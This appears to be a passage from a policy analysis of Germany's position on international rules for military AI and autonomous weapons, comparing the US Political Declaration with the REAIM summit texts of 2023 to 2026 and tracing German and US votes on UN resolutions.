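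The other side argues that a treaty without the main military powers would change little. South Korea and Japan both told the September meeting that rules can't be effective without the major states, and Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues made the same point in 2022. If Germany joined a treaty and Russia did not, the treaty would restrict the Bundeswehr but not the army it most needs to deter. Supporters can answer that a treaty also affects states outside it, because it makes a weapon disreputable and harder to buy. This is plausible, but such pressure works better on weapons that armies can do without than on ones they consider decisive.

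Little in the Geneva record suggests that the Declaration itself caused the delay. At least three of the seven governments that proposed negotiations (Austria, New Zealand and Panama) had endorsed it. Germany moved closer to supporting a treaty after endorsing the Declaration. Russia opposes new rules and never joined the Declaration. The United States, which drafted the Declaration, resists a treaty, but it held that existing law was adequate before drafting it.

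Germany told the UN in 2025 that it contributes to the Declaration "in full complementarity". The phrase follows a passage on REAIM and the UN resolution on military AI, and Germany discusses the GGE separately, so the phrase does not strictly apply to the talks on autonomous weapons. The Declaration is still compatible with those talks, since a state that endorses it remains free to seek a ban.

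Germany's choice of forum is a bigger obstacle to a treaty than its endorsement of the US declaration. In 2022, the SWP researchers urged Germany to prepare for talks in NATO, the EU or the General Assembly in case the Geneva talks failed. Germany has kept the CCW as its main forum, which includes the major powers but allows either Russia or the United States to veto the treaty Germany wants.

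## What has Germany signed at the REAIM summits, and where does the United States stand?

Germany has endorsed the closing texts of all three REAIM summits: the Call to Action (The Hague, 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) and Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026). The United States endorsed the first two but declined to endorse Pathways, although that text has much in common with the Declaration.

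### The Call to Action

The Netherlands organised the summit in The Hague, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The United States unveiled its first draft of the Declaration there, but the summit had its own text.

Most of the 25 points in that text only recognise or affirm something. The endorsers admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do in the military domain. They warn that adopting AI too late may leave a state behind militarily, and that adopting it without enough testing may cause unintended harm. REAIM (2023) also invited states to act by developing national strategies and principles, exchanging good practices and training their people.

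The endorsers promise to work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions", and they stress human oversight, bearing in mind that people have limited time and capacity. The text does not use the phrase "human control". Its promise is weaker than a promise of control, since a commander can be answerable for an attack without having had any real chance to stop it.

The text's modest wording made it easy to endorse. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 endorsing states, including Germany and every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* put the number above 60. China has not endorsed any other REAIM text.

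### The Blueprint for Action

The Blueprint of September 2024 has 20 paragraphs and is more specific than the Call to Action. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, singled out the Blueprint's passages on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data. The Call to Action had already covered data, but nuclear weapons and legal reviews were new to REAIM.

On nuclear weapons, the endorsers of the Seoul text call it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use. The United States had removed almost the same language from the Declaration a year earlier. The endorsers add that the passage is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which probably reassured states that did not want to legitimise such weapons. Germany accepted the passage, so by 2024 at least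 it did not object to such a limit in a non-binding text.

The Blueprint also comes closer to Germany's position in Geneva. According to REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), states need to maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures relating to "human judgement and control over the use of force". The word "appropriate" again lets each government set the level of involvement. Another paragraph states that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. In its 2025 submission to the UN, Germany likewise insisted that technological progress "must not be hampered".

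The summit drew participants from 96 countries, and 61 countries endorsed the Blueprint, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Reuters' *South Korea summit drafts 'blueprint' for AI use in military* (2024) named the United States among the endorsers. China attended but did not sign, AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

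### Pathways to Action and the fall in support

The third summit was due in September 2025, but took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its text has 28 numbered paragraphs, 21 of them recommendations, and is the most practical of the three. In it, REAIM (2026) invites states to:

- consider the legal, humanitarian and operational risks of a system before deployment, and update the assessment as conditions change;
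- put personnel through a structured training phase before operational use;
- write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement;
- keep audit trails, with a way to report incidents;
- name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer;
- share information on oversight and legal reviews where national security allows.

Germany's planned chief AI officers come close to such a focal point, but an officer who coordinates AI adoption may not be responsible for restraining it.

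Pathways is less explicit than the Blueprint about control over the use of force. Its main passage on the human role says that software that helps commanders decide "should support, not replace" human judgement. Pathways says the level of human involvement required depends on the context, the system's function, and human factors such as training and fatigue. The passage is useful for programs that propose targets, which Germany's proposed ban in Geneva would not cover, but Pathways has no equivalent rule for weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

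The nuclear passage is gone too. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. But the United States had accepted such a passage in Seoul. Its attitude seems to have changed afterwards. In November 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

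Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed Pathways on 5 February, Waldersee reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Germany was one of them, along with France, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), a later, undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names, well short of the totals for The Hague and Seoul.

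Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries unsure how transatlantic relations would develop and hesitant to sign joint agreements. Another reason, according to Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, was that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS also blames the delay, during which governments lost momentum.

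The tension with Washington probably mattered, but its effect is hard to measure. Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states are missing from the Spanish list, yet all five had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI months earlier despite US opposition. Deference to Washington would explain their absence only if it had grown over the winter, when the dispute over Greenland worsened relations.

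### Will there be a fourth summit?

The A Coruña meeting ended without any announcement of a fourth summit. RSIS asked who would host one and what it could usefully do after three closing texts. RSIS suggested that governments stop drafting such texts and work on putting guardrails into practice. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that REAIM was "at an inflection point" (UNIDIR, 2026) and called for coherence as the UN's own work on military AI grew.

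It was unclear who would host the next REAIM summit until June 2026, when Kenya announced one in Nairobi for April 2027. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) takes this as a sign that REAIM's sponsors still value the summits, especially because companies attend. The purpose of the Nairobi meeting is less settled. Just Security suggests using it to give countries of the global south better access to the people who build the technology, a more modest aim than creating new rules.

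### How close are the REAIM texts to the Declaration?

| Subject | Declaration (November 2023) | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Responsible human chain of command and control, in the preamble | Human responsibility and oversight | Human involvement, including judgement and control over force | Human judgement, with AI in support |
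| Nuclear weapons | No mention | No mention | Human control and involvement | No mention |
| Legal review of weapons | An example of "appropriate steps" | No mention | Support for effective procedures | A direct recommendation |
| Testing | Over a system's whole life | A warning against too little | A topic for further dialogue | Part of policy, doctrine and procurement |
| Switching a system off | An example of a safeguard | No mention | No mention | No mention |
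| Incident reports | No mention | No mention | No mention | Part of record-keeping |

All four texts require respect for international law and call for personnel who understand what their systems can and cannot do, but none bans a weapon. A defence ministry that fully carried out the Declaration would already be doing much of what Pathways recommends. Pathways mainly adds risk assessments, incident reports and exchanges of information between governments. Only the Declaration calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems, and only it mentions an off switch.

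The larger difference is who runs the two processes. The United States steered the Declaration, whereas REAIM's hosts rotate, and companies, universities and campaign groups take part alongside governments. REAIM has also drawn in states beyond the United States' usual partners, such as China in 2023 and Pakistan in 2026. This partly answers Depp's complaint that the Declaration unites governments that already agree, although China's support did not last. Russia received no invitation because of its invasion of Ukraine, and has called the process "destructive", according to Just Security.

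The Blueprint names the Declaration among several initiatives that should complement each other. Pathways refers to the GGE and two UN resolutions on military AI, but not to the Declaration.

### Germany's votes at the UN and the Paris declaration

Germany belonged to the core group that promoted the earlier of those resolutions, 79/239. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 as its first resolution on military AI, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The United States voted in favour of the resolution, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and Germany wrote its April 2025 submission in response.

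A year later Germany and the United States were on opposite sides. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had also sponsored the 2024 text, proposed a resolution to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva, and Germany again co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The recorded votes against came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China voted in favour. The United States also switched from yes to no on the separate resolution on autonomous weapons, a switch that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration in Washington.

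The talks, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first of their kind under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many of them favoured an open-ended working group that any member could join. Russia attended and submitted a paper despite its vote, but the United States did not attend. There appear to be no reports of a vote on a 2026 successor to resolution 80/58.

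Between the two UN votes on military AI, Germany endorsed another non-binding text, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems. It was issued at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and 27 countries had endorsed it by the end of that month, according to the European Union (2025). It is narrower than the REAIM texts because it covers only weapons, but its main subject is human control. Its influence on the German defence ministry's AI concept is also clearer than that of the American Declaration.

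### Why did the United States decline?

No American official appears to have publicly explained the refusal at A Coruña. The closest thing to a reason is the United States' *Explanation of vote* on the 2025 military-AI resolution, given three months earlier. In it, the American delegation promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", warned of a global regime that would constrain American forces, and welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN".

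REAIM is outside the UN, so this objection does not strictly apply to it. However, Pathways refers to resolution 80/58, which Washington had just opposed, and presents REAIM as a way to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". An administration that wanted to keep the UN away from military AI had some reason to dislike this link to the UN. It may also have disliked the recommendations on sharing information, even though they include an exception for national security.

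The principles in Pathways are unlikely to be why the United States refused to endorse it, because the United States had put most of them into its own Declaration. The Biden administration wrote the Declaration and endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint. The Trump administration, in office since January 2025, has shown little commitment to that work. In its explanation of vote, it praised the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and ethical principles for AI but did not mention the Declaration. Just Security reported that by July 2026 the United States had suspended its efforts on the Declaration, although it had not rejected REAIM as firmly as it had rejected a role for the UN. Refusing to endorse Pathways did not cancel the American endorsement of the Declaration, but it makes that endorsement a poor guide to current policy.

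The United States still supports some statements about human control. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the same month the United States helped weaken the outcome of the CCW Review Conference. They agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work or which decisions count as major.
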